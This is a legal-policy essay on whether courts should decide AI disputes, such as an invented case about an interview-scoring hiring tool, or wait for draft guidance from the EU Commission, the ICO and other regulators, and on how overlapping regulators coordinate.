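# When courts should rule on AI practices and when they should wait for regulators' guidance

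## The choice between ruling and waiting

Courts in the United States and Europe are hearing disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) practices while regulators are still working out their guidance on the same practices. Guidance is a regulator's published account of how it reads the law or means to apply it. In May 2026 the European Commission sought comments on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which concern systems that carry some of the heaviest duties under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had begun consulting in March on its own draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

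Lawsuits over AI continue while regulators prepare guidance. A judge who rules now risks ruling prematurely, before the emergence of facts or expertise that would probably have changed the decision. Waiting may leave the parties without an answer for months or years, and the guidance may not be binding when it arrives. Sometimes there may be little guidance to wait for. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that, at a Federal Bar Association discussion in California, the new chief judge of the Northern District asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI.

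### An invented dispute

Suppose a retail chain hires shop staff through recorded interviews. Applicants answer five set questions on camera. Software licensed from a vendor transcribes the answers, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks them. Recruiters normally open only the recordings near the top of the list.

Three rejected applicants sue the chain. They claim that the tool marks down people with strong accents or speech impairments, which would be discrimination. They also claim that no person really reviewed their applications, in breach of a rule on automated decisions. They want compensation and an order that the chain stop using the tool. Two months before they sued, the regulator had published draft guidance on such tools and invited comments. The regulator proposes a test for when human review is real and describes the bias checks it expects employers to run. It has given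 no date for the final version. The chain asks the court to wait for that version, and the applicants object. The chain is still using the tool to hire.

The tool closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of high-risk systems, software that evaluates applicants' written or oral answers in an online assessment, scores them, and produces the ranking that determines who gets an interview. The lawsuit also resembles real cases. In June 2026, a US federal judge refused to dismiss AI hiring claims against the software company Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

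Even a final version of the Commission's example would leave much of such a lawsuit open. The chain would learn that its tool very probably counts as high-risk, but not whether the tool discriminated against three particular people. The rules for high-risk systems of this type apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), and the European Commission warns that a system on its list of examples must still comply with other legislation. If one side asks the judge to wait, the judge therefore has to look at which questions in the case the regulator's document would answer.

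### Deference on timing and deference on content

The chain wants deference on timing, which means the court would let the regulator address the question first. Deference on content is the weight the court gives the regulator's answer when the court decides. Lawyers use the word "deference" for both, so the two are easy to confuse, but a judge who agrees to wait for the regulator's answer has not agreed to follow it.

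A court can decide separately whether to wait for a regulator's guidance and whether to follow it. The judge in the hiring dispute might pause the case for six months, read the final guidance, and conclude that the regulator has misread the statute. Or she might rule without waiting and still adopt the draft's test for human review because she finds the reasoning good.

In the United States, the distinction between deferring to an agency's interpretation and waiting for its guidance has mattered more in practice since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that made federal courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Federal judges now decide the statute's best meaning themselves, and guidance can persuade them but not bind them, as Kelley and Malaver-Reyes (2024) explain in *The Artificial Intelligence Angle*. The ruling changed how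 much courts defer to what an agency says, but a court's power to wait rests on other grounds.

The change does weaken one argument for waiting, though. If the judge is free to reject the regulator's reading, anyone defending a pause has to explain why it is worth spending six months to obtain it. The best reply is probably that courts hear expert witnesses on the same terms. A judge may reject an expert's opinion and still decide better for having heard it, provided the expert knows something the judge does not. So the case for a pause depends less on the regulator's authority and more on what its staff have learned.

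### The ladder of guidance

Whether a court should wait also depends on the kind of document it would be waiting for, because regulators state their views in several forms with very different legal effects.

| Form | In the hiring dispute | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or press release | The head of the regulator tells a conference that interview scoring worries her | Nobody |
| Draft guidance | The text now out for comment | Nobody, and the regulator may still change it |
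| Final guidance | The text that the regulator adopts after the comments | Usually neither the public nor the courts; the regulator may order its own staff to follow it |
| Binding rule | A regulation that requires yearly tests for bias | Everyone within its scope, including the regulator, unless a court strikes it down |
| Individual enforcement decision | An order that this chain stop using the tool | The chain, subject to appeal |

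The enforcement decision comes last because it has the most concrete consequences, but it has the narrowest reach. It does not bind the chain's competitors, although their lawyers will read it.

Draft guidance influences behavior well before it has any legal standing. The European Commission marks its guidelines on the AI Act as "still a draft document" and says they are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Yet the law firm Gowling WLG, in *EU AI Act* (2026), told most businesses that the only sensible approach was to adopt the draft as a roadmap. In the UK, the ICO will withdraw its previous guidance only once the new version is final. This has left employers with an old text that predates a change in the law and a new one that the regulator may still revise.

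US law divides final guidance into two types, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021). Interpretive rules explain how an agency reads a statute or regulation, and policy statements explain how it intends to use its discretion. An agency can issue either without following the procedure for legislative rules, which are binding and normally require the agency to publish a proposal and take public comments. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court likewise said that legislative rules have the "force and effect of law" and interpretive rules do not. Whether an interpretive rule can bind the agency that wrote it is less settled.

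The chain could therefore legally ignore the final guidance, but it might not dare. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found in its Recommendation 2017-5 that companies often feel pressure to follow policy statements. A company may need the agency's approval before it can operate. It may face repeated inspections under rules that nobody can satisfy perfectly, and so want a reputation for good faith. Or it may be unwilling to risk an enforcement case because of what the case would cost, even if the company won. The recommendation draws on interviews that Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, conducted with 135 people in agencies, industry and non-governmental organizations. Such interviews are good evidence of how the pressure works, but weaker evidence of how often it determines what a company does.

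The pressure can also hurt the people a law protects. ACUS points out that when an agency promises to treat companies more leniently than the statute requires, it can deprive those people of the statute's protection. If the regulator in the hiring dispute decided that a ten-second glance at a score counts as real human review, employers would have little reason to do more, and future applicants would be worse off even though no binding rule had changed.

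Some countries have codes that fall between final guidance and binding rules. In the UK, the ICO has a statutory duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, and the ICO must have regard to it in enforcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code will draw on the ICO's draft guidance and on the evidence about AI agents that the ICO was collecting until 20 November 2026, which Rijo (2026) described in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. A British judge hearing the chain's request would need to ask which document the chain meant, because the guidance should come sooner but the code will carry more weight.

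Companies can generally challenge a binding US regulation (a "legislative rule") in court as soon as it takes effect. With guidance, the Congressional Research Service notes, courts have sometimes refused to hear a challenge until the agency applies it to someone. A private lawsuit may then be the first time a judge reviews the regulator's reading of the law, and a court that waits for the guidance will still have to review that reading afterwards.

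### What courts and regulators do well

Courts exist to settle disputes and must eventually give the applicants an answer. They are also good at establishing what happened between two parties. The judge can order the chain to hand over its scores and access logs, and can have the vendor's engineer testify under oath and face cross-examination by the applicants' lawyer. A consultation would be no better at establishing whether a recruiter ever opened three particular recordings. Judges also interpret statutes regularly, usually by reading one provision against the rest of the law, which a specialist agency may know less well.

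Few judges know much about machine learning, a concern Justice Elena Kagan raised during argument in the cases that ended *Chevron*. According to FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws*, she presumed that Congress would want "people who actually know about AI" to decide policy-laden questions about it. In the same article, Berkeley law professor Kenneth Bamberger warned that courts might have to define "frontier model", a term whose meaning could change as the technology does.

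Regulators can also look beyond the parties to a single case. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers for its work on AI in recruitment, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that many were using hiring tools without recognizing that these triggered specific duties under data protection law. A judge hearing one retail chain's case could not have found that out. Consultation also reaches people who will never be parties to a lawsuit or an enforcement case, and ACUS considers it especially valuable to them. A policy statement can spare a whole industry the expense of learning the rules through one enforcement case after another. It also suits uncertain conditions better than a binding rule, partly because an agency can replace it quickly.

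All of this assumes that the regulator has done the work. Kelley and Malaver-Reyes doubted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, had done so. As of 2024, they wrote, the EEOC had issued nothing on AI for over a year, its full membership had never voted on its existing AI guidance, and it had not put that guidance through public comment. Its one recent hearing on AI had included no vendors of the tools. The two lawyers work at Littler, a firm that represents employers, and employers tend to gain when courts discount the EEOC. But a judge can check each of those points, and should do so before crediting any agency with expertise.

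Easy revision also makes guidance less stable. In *Perez*, the U.S. Supreme Court recounts that the Department of Labor said in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not qualify for an exemption from overtime pay, reversed itself in 2006 under new regulations, and changed position again in 2010. An employer who waited for the department's view would have received a different answer depending on the year.

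In the hiring dispute, the court is clearly the one to decide whether anyone looked at the applications. The regulator is far better placed to find out which tests for bias are feasible across the industry. What the statute means by human review is harder to settle, because the answer depends on both the legal text and how recruiters actually use scores. Judges make the final decision on that question, but it is also the one where a good explanation from the regulator could help them most.

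### Between ruling and waiting

The chain and the applicants have given the judge two options, a full pause or a full trial, but she has others and can combine them.

A pause, which American lawyers call a stay, is a court order that suspends all or part of a case until a date or an event. The judge could suspend the claim about human review, which overlaps most with the draft, and let the discrimination claim go ahead. The chain would have to disclose its scores now, and the applicants could start analyzing them. But both claims involve the same recruiters and engineer, who might have to testify twice.

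Interim relief is a temporary order, or a promise that a party makes to the court, that limits harm until the decision. The judge can protect people who apply next month without banning the tool. The chain could promise to have a recruiter watch the recording of every applicant whom the tool ranks too low for an interview, and to keep all recordings and scores. A pause would then do much less harm, and the chain's willingness to make that promise is a fair indication of how much it wants the pause.

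The judge can also ask the regulator for its view. In the United States, an agency often gives its view in an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. This may take weeks, while final guidance takes a year. But an agency that writes for a particular lawsuit has heard from fewer people than one that consults an industry, and it may favor one side. Kelley and Malaver-Reyes say that the EEOC almost never files in support of employers. The court also doesn't have to use the brief. They mention a district court that decided an AI hiring case without acknowledging the EEOC's brief, and they suggest that courts may be losing interest in agencies' views. One case is weak evidence for that, since judges often don't mention briefs they didn't need.

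Finally, the judge can rule narrowly, settling the dispute on its own facts and leaving wider questions open. If the logs show that nobody opened the three recordings, she can hold that there was no human review, without deciding how long a recruiter has to look or what he has to look at. Final guidance would be very unlikely to make such a ruling wrong. But other employers would learn almost nothing from it, and it would give little help to a court in a later case where a recruiter glanced at the score for ten seconds.

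A judge who receives such a request must first find out whether useful guidance is coming, and from which regulator. Then she needs a legal ground for a pause, and has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of ruling too soon. If she pauses the case, she must set the terms and decide how the pause ends. If she cannot wait, perhaps because the application is urgent, she must choose how much to decide. Either way, she must decide how much weight to give the regulator's view.

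## Checking whether there is guidance worth waiting for

When the chain asks the judge to wait, it assumes that the regulator will publish something useful before the court needs it. She can test that assumption with four questions:

1. Does the dispute turn on a technical or policy question, or on ordinary law such as deceit or discrimination?
2. Will the guidance answer that question?
3. When will the guidance probably arrive?
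4. Will it still describe the system in dispute when it does?

Running the checks in this order saves work, because nobody has to estimate a publication date for guidance on the wrong subject. The judge should run them separately for each disputed issue, since the same document may help with one claim and be irrelevant to another.

### Ordinary law or a technical question

American judges have so far handled AI mostly with law that is older than the technology. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's online repository of federal court opinions in April 2026 and found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026. The team developed categories by reading small batches together, then had the language model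 GPT-5 sort the rest. Two people checked a random 50 by hand, and the agreement score for dispute areas was 0.86 out of a perfect 1.

| Dispute area | An example of the allegations | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | A party used AI improperly to write a court filing | 217 |
| Intellectual property | A developer trained its model on copyrighted books | 135 |
| Consumer protection | A company exaggerated what its AI could do | 86 |
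| Data protection | An app recorded users' facial geometry without consent | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | A railway relied on AI track monitoring instead of fencing | 38 |
| Justice and equity | A hiring system disadvantaged applicants over 40 | 22 |
| Anti-competition | A dominant platform built AI into its products to shut out rivals | 18 |

Most opinions in the largest group concern how litigants used AI in their own lawsuits. In the 342 opinions outside that group, courts relied mainly on existing doctrines and made little new law specific to AI. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Click Profit*, for example, the court found that the defendants had made false or unsubstantiated claims about using AI to pick profitable products for online sale. The court had to establish what the defendants had promised and whether they had any basis for it, so guidance on AI would have added very little.

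An old statute can still raise a new technical question, so the judge should look at what the parties disagree about rather than the age of the law. In the hiring dispute, discrimination law is familiar. Whether the tool gave lower scores to people with strong accents is a question of evidence, which a statistician with access to the scores can help answer. Which bias checks a careful employer should run is partly a technical question and partly a policy question, because the answer depends on how much error society will tolerate. That issue passes the first check, and so does the test for real human review.

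Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 147 of the incidents, or about 15%, but only 22 of the 559 opinions (4%) fell under justice and equity. Excluding opinions on AI in legal proceedings raises that share to about 6%. Intellectual property accounted for 135 opinions, but the nearest category in the database had only two incidents. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 261 incidents and had no clear counterpart in the opinions. A single researcher matched the two sets of categories, which makes the exact ratios unreliable. Still, a judge with a discrimination case probably has fewer AI precedents to draw on than one with a copyright case, and may benefit more from a regulator's work.

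Written opinions leave out disputes that the parties settled or took to private arbitration, and this collection has no state court cases. The search would also have missed opinions that refer to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system" but never to AI. Many cases end on a preliminary point, such as whether the plaintiff suffered a concrete injury, before the court considers what the system did. The count also doesn't measure how well the judges decided. If they used old doctrines because no guidance existed, we cannot tell from their opinions whether guidance would have changed the result.

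If the chain also argues that the applicants agreed to arbitration, the judge should settle that question before ruling on the chain's request. The regulator's guidance has no bearing on that question, and resolving it might end the case.

### Whether the guidance will answer it

Guidance on the same subject as a lawsuit may not address the disputed question. For example, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission leaves the resulting duties to later guidelines. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists several that the Commission planned to develop during 2026, including separate ones on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of the companies that supply and use them. A judge deciding how closely a recruiter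 must supervise a tool that scores job applicants would need one of those, so waiting for the Commission to finish the classification guidelines would not help her.

Guidance may also not be worth waiting for because the answer is already fairly clear. The chain's tool closely matches one of the draft's examples of a high-risk system. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy (2026), the draft excludes purely procedural functions such as scheduling interviews, but the tool does far more than that. A supplier can sometimes avoid the classification by showing that its system doesn't materially influence decisions. But that exemption never covers systems that profile people, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that recruitment systems usually profile people in some way. The rule on profiling is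 in the AI Act itself, so the Commission can't remove it when it revises the guidelines. If the judge needed to classify the chain's tool, she could do so now with little risk of error.

Suppose the vendor's software also tried to read applicants' emotions from their voices. The judge would then have to consider the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, which has applied since February 2025. The European Commission has already published guidelines on the banned practices, so there would be nothing to wait for.

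The Commission and the EDPB, the body of national data protection authorities, have announced joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. These could be more relevant to the applicants' second claim, because the GDPR contains the EU's general rule on automated decisions. But the announcement gives only the topic, so the guidelines might explain what counts as human review in hiring, or deal mainly with how a company can combine the risk assessments that the two laws require. Until the chain can point to text on human review, it has little basis for asking the court to pause. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also set no date for these guidelines.

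The regulator's draft in the hiring dispute is more promising. It already proposes a test for human review, so the final version will very probably address that issue. The bias checks might help the judge decide what the chain should do in future, but not whether it discriminated in the past.

### When it will probably arrive

The AI Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk duties were due to apply. That looked possible because, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission had held a first consultation on classification from 6 June to 18 July 2025.

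The Commission missed the February deadline for its guidance on high-risk AI, then confirmed a further delay. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* describes this as the second missed deadline. Officials said they needed more time to take in the comments they had received, and spoke of a "revised timeline". The draft appeared on 19 May, 106 days after the legal deadline. The Commission first gave the public until 23 June to comment, then extended this to 23 July.

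Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that it was unclear in May when the Commission would finish the guidelines, or whether it would seek comments on another draft. By late July, according to Secure Privacy, the Commission was promising to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It has also promised to consult the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, before adoption. The European Commission's news item on the Board's 18 November meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), does not mention the guidelines. This is weak evidence that the Board has not been consulted, since a short news item may leave things out and the Commission can consult the Board in writing. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

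The related documents are also running late. In November the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, and it is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

An official deadline sometimes marks only the start of an agency's work. In the United States, a presidential executive order of 11 December 2025 gave the Federal Trade Commission until 11 March 2026 to issue a policy statement on when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The order required the Federal Communications Commission only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws. An agency can open a proceeding on time and still be years from a result. Neither the policy statement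 nor a disclosure standard would help the judge decide whether a recruiter had really reviewed an application. They could matter if the applicants sued under a state AI law and the chain argued that federal law overrode it. The chain should then have to show her an adopted text, because a deadline doesn't prove that the agency met it.

### The legislature's decision to wait

Late guidance helped change the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. More than 110 European businesses and other groups lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, largely because they were running out of time to prepare and still lacked the guidance and technical standards they needed. Duball writes that the Commission's lateness played a key role in speeding the amendments through. On 26 January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission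 official, told a committee of the European Parliament that the amendments would allow "a bit more time" to work on guidelines or standards.

The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. They moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. The new date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

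Pausing the applicants' case would differ from the legislature's postponement, which the chain might cite as an example for the court to follow. Legislators postponed particular duties for everyone, before those duties applied, and set a new date. They left data protection and discrimination law in force. A court that paused the case would be delaying a decision on something that had already happened to the applicants, under laws the legislature chose not to suspend. The postponement even weakens the chain's request, because high-risk duties that start in December 2027 can hardly decide a dispute about applications it rejected in 2026, and guidance on duties that don't apply would be of little use to the court.

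The new date also gave the Commission less reason to hurry. It published its draft guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties on 8 May 2026, according to the certification body NSF (2026), and adopted the final version on 20 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That was 73 days later and two weeks before most of the Act's remaining rules came into force. The high-risk draft came out 11 days after the transparency draft, but its consultation was still open when the Commission adopted the transparency guidelines. The high-risk draft was also much longer and more contested, so the new date was probably not the only reason for its slower progress. Even so, a judge should ask whether the regulator will face any consequences for being late, and expect a longer wait if it won't.

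### Turning missed dates into an estimate

A judge can use a regulator's record of missed dates to estimate roughly how far to trust the next one. The judge can start with the official date, add the regulator's past delays, and check whether the remaining steps fit within that time. The EU's high-risk guidelines are a worked example, starting from the promise to adopt them by the end of 2026.

The first step is to measure the past delay to the final guidelines, which the law required by 2 February. Even if the Commission keeps its latest promise by publishing them on the last day of the year, they will be almost 11 months late. Secure Privacy describes the guidelines as roughly three and a half months late, but that figure covers only the delay to the draft.

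These figures give three possible dates for the guidelines. The optimistic one is 31 December 2026. Adding the 106 days by which the draft was late gives mid-April 2027, which also fits the AI Board's calendar, since the Board could discuss the text in early March. Adding the full 11 months gives late November 2027, only days before the duties begin, when pressure on the Commission would be highest. So a court considering a pause for these guidelines should probably plan on spring 2027 and ask whether it could tolerate a wait until the end of that year.

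All three dates are rough because they rest on the history of one document. The Commission worked much faster on the transparency guidelines, but at that pace it would have finished the high-risk guidelines by 31 July 2026, about a week after the consultation closed. The technical standards for high-risk systems suggest that the three dates may be too hopeful. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, and had published one standard by October 2026, with the rest still in development. Standards are harder to agree on than guidelines, and different organizations write them, so these delays are better treated as a worst case than as a forecast. American agencies also miss their dates, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with a rule on menthol cigarettes.

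The regulator in the hiring dispute has given no date, so the judge has no official estimate to adjust. She can ask the regulator which steps remain and how long its earlier guidance took. Suppose its last three documents took 7, 9 and 16 months to go from draft to final text. The regulator published the current draft two months before the applicants sued, so she might expect the final version about 7 months after the lawsuit began, but should be ready for 14. If the regulator will not estimate a date even in private correspondence with the court, she should give more weight to the longer figure.

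She should then compare that estimate with when she would otherwise decide the issue. If the parties need eight months to exchange scores and logs, question witnesses and prepare expert reports, the final guidance will probably arrive before she needs it, and a pause would gain the court nothing. The chain's request makes sense only if the guidance will arrive after she would otherwise rule, but soon enough that the applicants can bear the delay.

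### Whether it will still fit the system

AI can change considerably while a regulator is writing its guidance. Uuk reports on an open letter of November 2026 in which several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, said that AI had changed sharply that year, as the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks. Guidance on AI and hacking begun in January would have been out of date before the end of the year. The signatories want stricter enforcement, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But the Commission was worried enough to question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and reports that new models are harder to monitor.

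A large improvement in AI models' hacking ability does not necessarily change how software scores an interview. The judge needs to know what has changed in this tool and whether the guidance depends on it. Guidance based on what a system is used for tends to last. The European Commission's draft takes this approach to employment, so a tool that ranks candidates stays in the same category when the vendor installs a newer model. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission also treats several linked AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision, so a vendor can't escape the classification by dividing the work among them. The Commission has also said that it may update its examples over time.

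Guidance on technical methods goes out of date faster. The chain's tool asks every applicant the same five questions, so an employer can test for bias by comparing how different groups score on each one. If the vendor replaced the fixed questions with an AI agent that chose each question based on the applicant's last answer, two applicants might have no question in common. Comparing scores question by question would then no longer work, even if the regulator had published that method only a month earlier. The proposed test for human review would remain much more useful, because a recruiter would still choose whether to open the recording.

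The two remedies the applicants want also concern different periods. Their compensation claim depends on the version of the tool that scored them, so guidance describing that version may still help even if the tool has since been updated. The order to stop using the tool concerns whatever the chain is running when the judge decides. She should therefore have the vendor identify and keep the version that scored the applicants. If the chain still wants her to wait, she should also ask whether it plans to replace the tool before the guidance arrives.

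## Finding the right regulator when several share the question

The chain's request has so far involved one regulator with one draft. In practice, several regulators may claim authority over the same hiring tool and disagree about it. The judge then has to work out whose guidance she would be waiting for, and whether that regulator will still be responsible for the question when she needs the answer.

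### Why several regulators cover the same tool

Lawmakers usually write laws about particular harms and put a different regulator in charge of each. In an EU country, the data protection authority would ask whether a person really reviewed the three applications. The equality body would ask whether the tool disadvantaged people with certain accents or disabilities. Once the high-risk duties apply, the authority that enforces the AI Act would look at how the vendor tested its software. If the vendor also sold practice interviews to job seekers and claimed that these raised their scores, the consumer authority could investigate that claim. And if most large employers used this vendor, the competition authority could ask whether its control of applicants' data kept rivals out of the market.

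Regulators also take up issues covered by laws that people associate with a different regulator. DLA Piper's *Diritto Intelligente Issue n. 19* describes a warning by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, about a workplace well-being tool called Myndoor, and connects the warning to the AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* reports that Italy's competition authority has looked into how Google carries out a duty under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms, even though the European Commission is the DMA's main enforcer.

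The United States has plenty of overlap too. Jotwell notes that fifteen federal agencies play a part in food safety, and President Obama once joked that one department handles salmon in fresh water and another handles them in salt water. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue that lawmakers frequently give overlapping powers to several agencies, that this pattern is very hard to eliminate, and that merging agencies wouldn't cure it. With the hiring tool, for example, a single AI regulator would still have to weigh applicants' privacy against the data needed for a bias test, and its powers would still overlap with those of whoever enforced employment law.

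One advantage of overlap is that one regulator can act when the others don't. In spring 2023, data protection authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further and temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks. A single European authority might have done the same, but if it had waited, nobody else could have stepped in.

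Those parallel investigations also meant that several authorities were questioning one company about the same product. Worse, regulators may reach different answers, as the Irish and Hamburg data protection authorities did over Meta's AI training. When the EDPB (2026) consulted on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and content, the public authorities that replied wanted help avoiding conflicting enforcement. Only 4 of the 33 responses came from public authorities, but they would have to deal with the conflicts.

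In the hiring dispute, suppose the draft comes from the data protection authority, which wants a recruiter to watch the recording before rejecting anyone. The equality body then advises employers to hide applicants' faces and voices from reviewers, because both can bias them. The chain can't follow both pieces of advice literally.

### How regulators coordinate

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* describes several ways for agencies to manage overlap, including joint policymaking, formal agreements, and requirements to consult one another. European regulators now use all three, though at very different speeds.

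Joint policymaking would help a judge most, because it gives her one text instead of two. The first joint text from the Commission and the EDPB concerns the DMA and the GDPR. As the EDPB's *DMA and GDPR* (2025) explains, the two bodies endorsed a first version in October 2025 and took comments until 4 December. The text covers questions such as when a platform has valid consent to combine a person's data from different services. It also describes how the Commission and national authorities should coordinate enforcement, and refers to the rule against punishing the same conduct twice, according to GRC Report's *Europe's Digital Rulebook Gets Its First Tune-Up* (2025).

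The consultation drew more than 100 responses. In March 2026 the Commission expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of the year (*Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation*, 2026). On 2 December the EDPB's website still listed the October 2025 version. The two bodies may still finish on time, but they have less than four weeks left. Their joint guidelines on the AI Act are further behind, and those on the GDPR and competition law are at an even earlier stage. At an event in October 2026, the EDPB (2026) and the Commission were still asking companies and others what the guidelines on the GDPR and competition law should cover.

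Formal agreements between regulators are also new in parts of this field. On 2 December 2026 the European Data Protection Board published the final version of its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*, which data protection authorities can use with regulators in other fields. Three weeks earlier it had written to the Commission about the need for a legal basis for exchanging information across regulatory fields. A judge shouldn't assume that the equality body has seen the data protection authority's file on the vendor, because the law may not clearly allow the authority to share it.

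Consultation on a specific question can be much faster. On 16 April 2026 the Commission asked the Board to comment on measures that would require Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines. Talus (2026), who chairs the Board, sent its comments 19 days later, on 5 May. The Board could answer quickly partly because it addressed only certain aspects of a concrete proposal. It warned that the same measures might not make data anonymous enough in other cases, but an answer that narrow is usually enough for a court with one dispute to decide.

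### The rule in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

EU law sometimes makes such consultation compulsory. The leading case began when the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Meta had abused its dominant position through Facebook's terms of use. Under those terms, Meta collected data about users' visits to other websites and apps and linked it to their Facebook accounts. The finding relied on a breach of the GDPR, which data protection authorities enforce. Meta argued that a competition authority had no authority to decide whether it had breached the GDPR.

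In *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a competition authority may make such a finding, provided that it respects the duty of sincere cooperation. This is the EU treaty duty under which public authorities must assist and respect one another in applying EU law. For a competition authority the ruling works out as follows:

1. **Need.** It may find a breach of the GDPR only where it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance.
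2. **Existing decisions.** It has to look for a decision by the national data protection authority or the lead authority on the same terms or similar ones. The lead authority is the one in the EU country where the company has its main establishment.
3. **No departure.** If such a decision exists, the competition authority can't depart from it.
4. **Consultation.** It must consult those authorities if it doubts how far their decision reaches, or if they are examining the same or similar terms. It must also consult them if they have done neither, but it thinks that the terms breach the GDPR.
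5. **Waiting.** The consultation should settle the doubt, or establish whether the competition authority has to wait for a data protection decision before starting its own assessment.
6. **Going ahead.** If the data protection authorities don't object, or don't reply within a reasonable time, it may continue.

The last step stops a silent regulator from blocking another one indefinitely, but the Court did not say how long a "reasonable time" is. The reference to similar terms could matter a great deal for AI, because a vendor often licenses the same software to many customers on nearly the same terms, and one decision about it might count in several later cases.

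Italian courts have since applied the duty outside competition law. Sarzana (2026), in *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*, describes the case of Telepass, a company whose app offered car insurance quotes. The competition authority, which also enforces consumer law in Italy, fined Telepass €2 million for failing to tell users that it shared their data with partner insurers. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the fine because the authority had never consulted the Garante. The authority appealed, arguing that the consumer code requires it to consult only sector regulators, such as those for energy or insurance, and that the judges had invented a new duty.

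In June 2026 Italy's Court of Cassation rejected that appeal. It held that the duty to consult follows from the principle of sincere cooperation, even if no national statute states it. Sarzana, a lawyer, reads this as a rule for every unfair-practices case that involves personal data. He is probably right about the practical effect, although the court had to decide only whether the administrative judges had exceeded their powers.

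### How far the rule reaches courts

Both rulings concern regulators' duties to each other, and neither requires a judge to consult the data protection authority before deciding the applicants' case. The best argument for extending the rule to courts is that the duty of sincere cooperation binds member states as a whole, including their courts, and that contradictory answers do the same damage whether they come from a court or a regulator.

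A competition authority can choose its cases, while a court has to decide the ones people bring to it. The GDPR lets people sue a company directly as well as complain to a regulator, and the right to sue would be worth much less if the regulator could hold up the lawsuit. Courts also review regulators' decisions, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that judges can never depart from a regulator's view.

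The judge should therefore follow the parts of the *Meta* rule that help her gather information, but the ban on departing from existing decisions should apply only to regulators. She can check whether any authority has already decided about this tool, and ask those with open investigations whether they expect to decide soon. If she disagrees with an existing decision, she should explain why. She can also set a date after which she will go ahead without a reply. The Board's 19 days are only one example, from two institutions that were already working together, so a court might allow six to eight weeks for a short written question.

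American judges have no treaty duty of this kind, but Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* outlines two approaches for cases in which federal agencies overlap. Courts can divide the field between the agencies and listen to whichever is responsible for the disputed part. Or they can act as coordinators and ask the other agencies what they think of the first agency's reading. The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey proposed the second approach while *Chevron* was still in force, when an agency found responsible for an area could also receive deference. It suits the present law better, because an agency now has to persuade the judge, and reasons that survive another agency's criticism are more likely to be good.

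### The OpenAI fine in Rome

Even when a judge has found the right regulator, the matter may later pass to another one, as happened after the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI.

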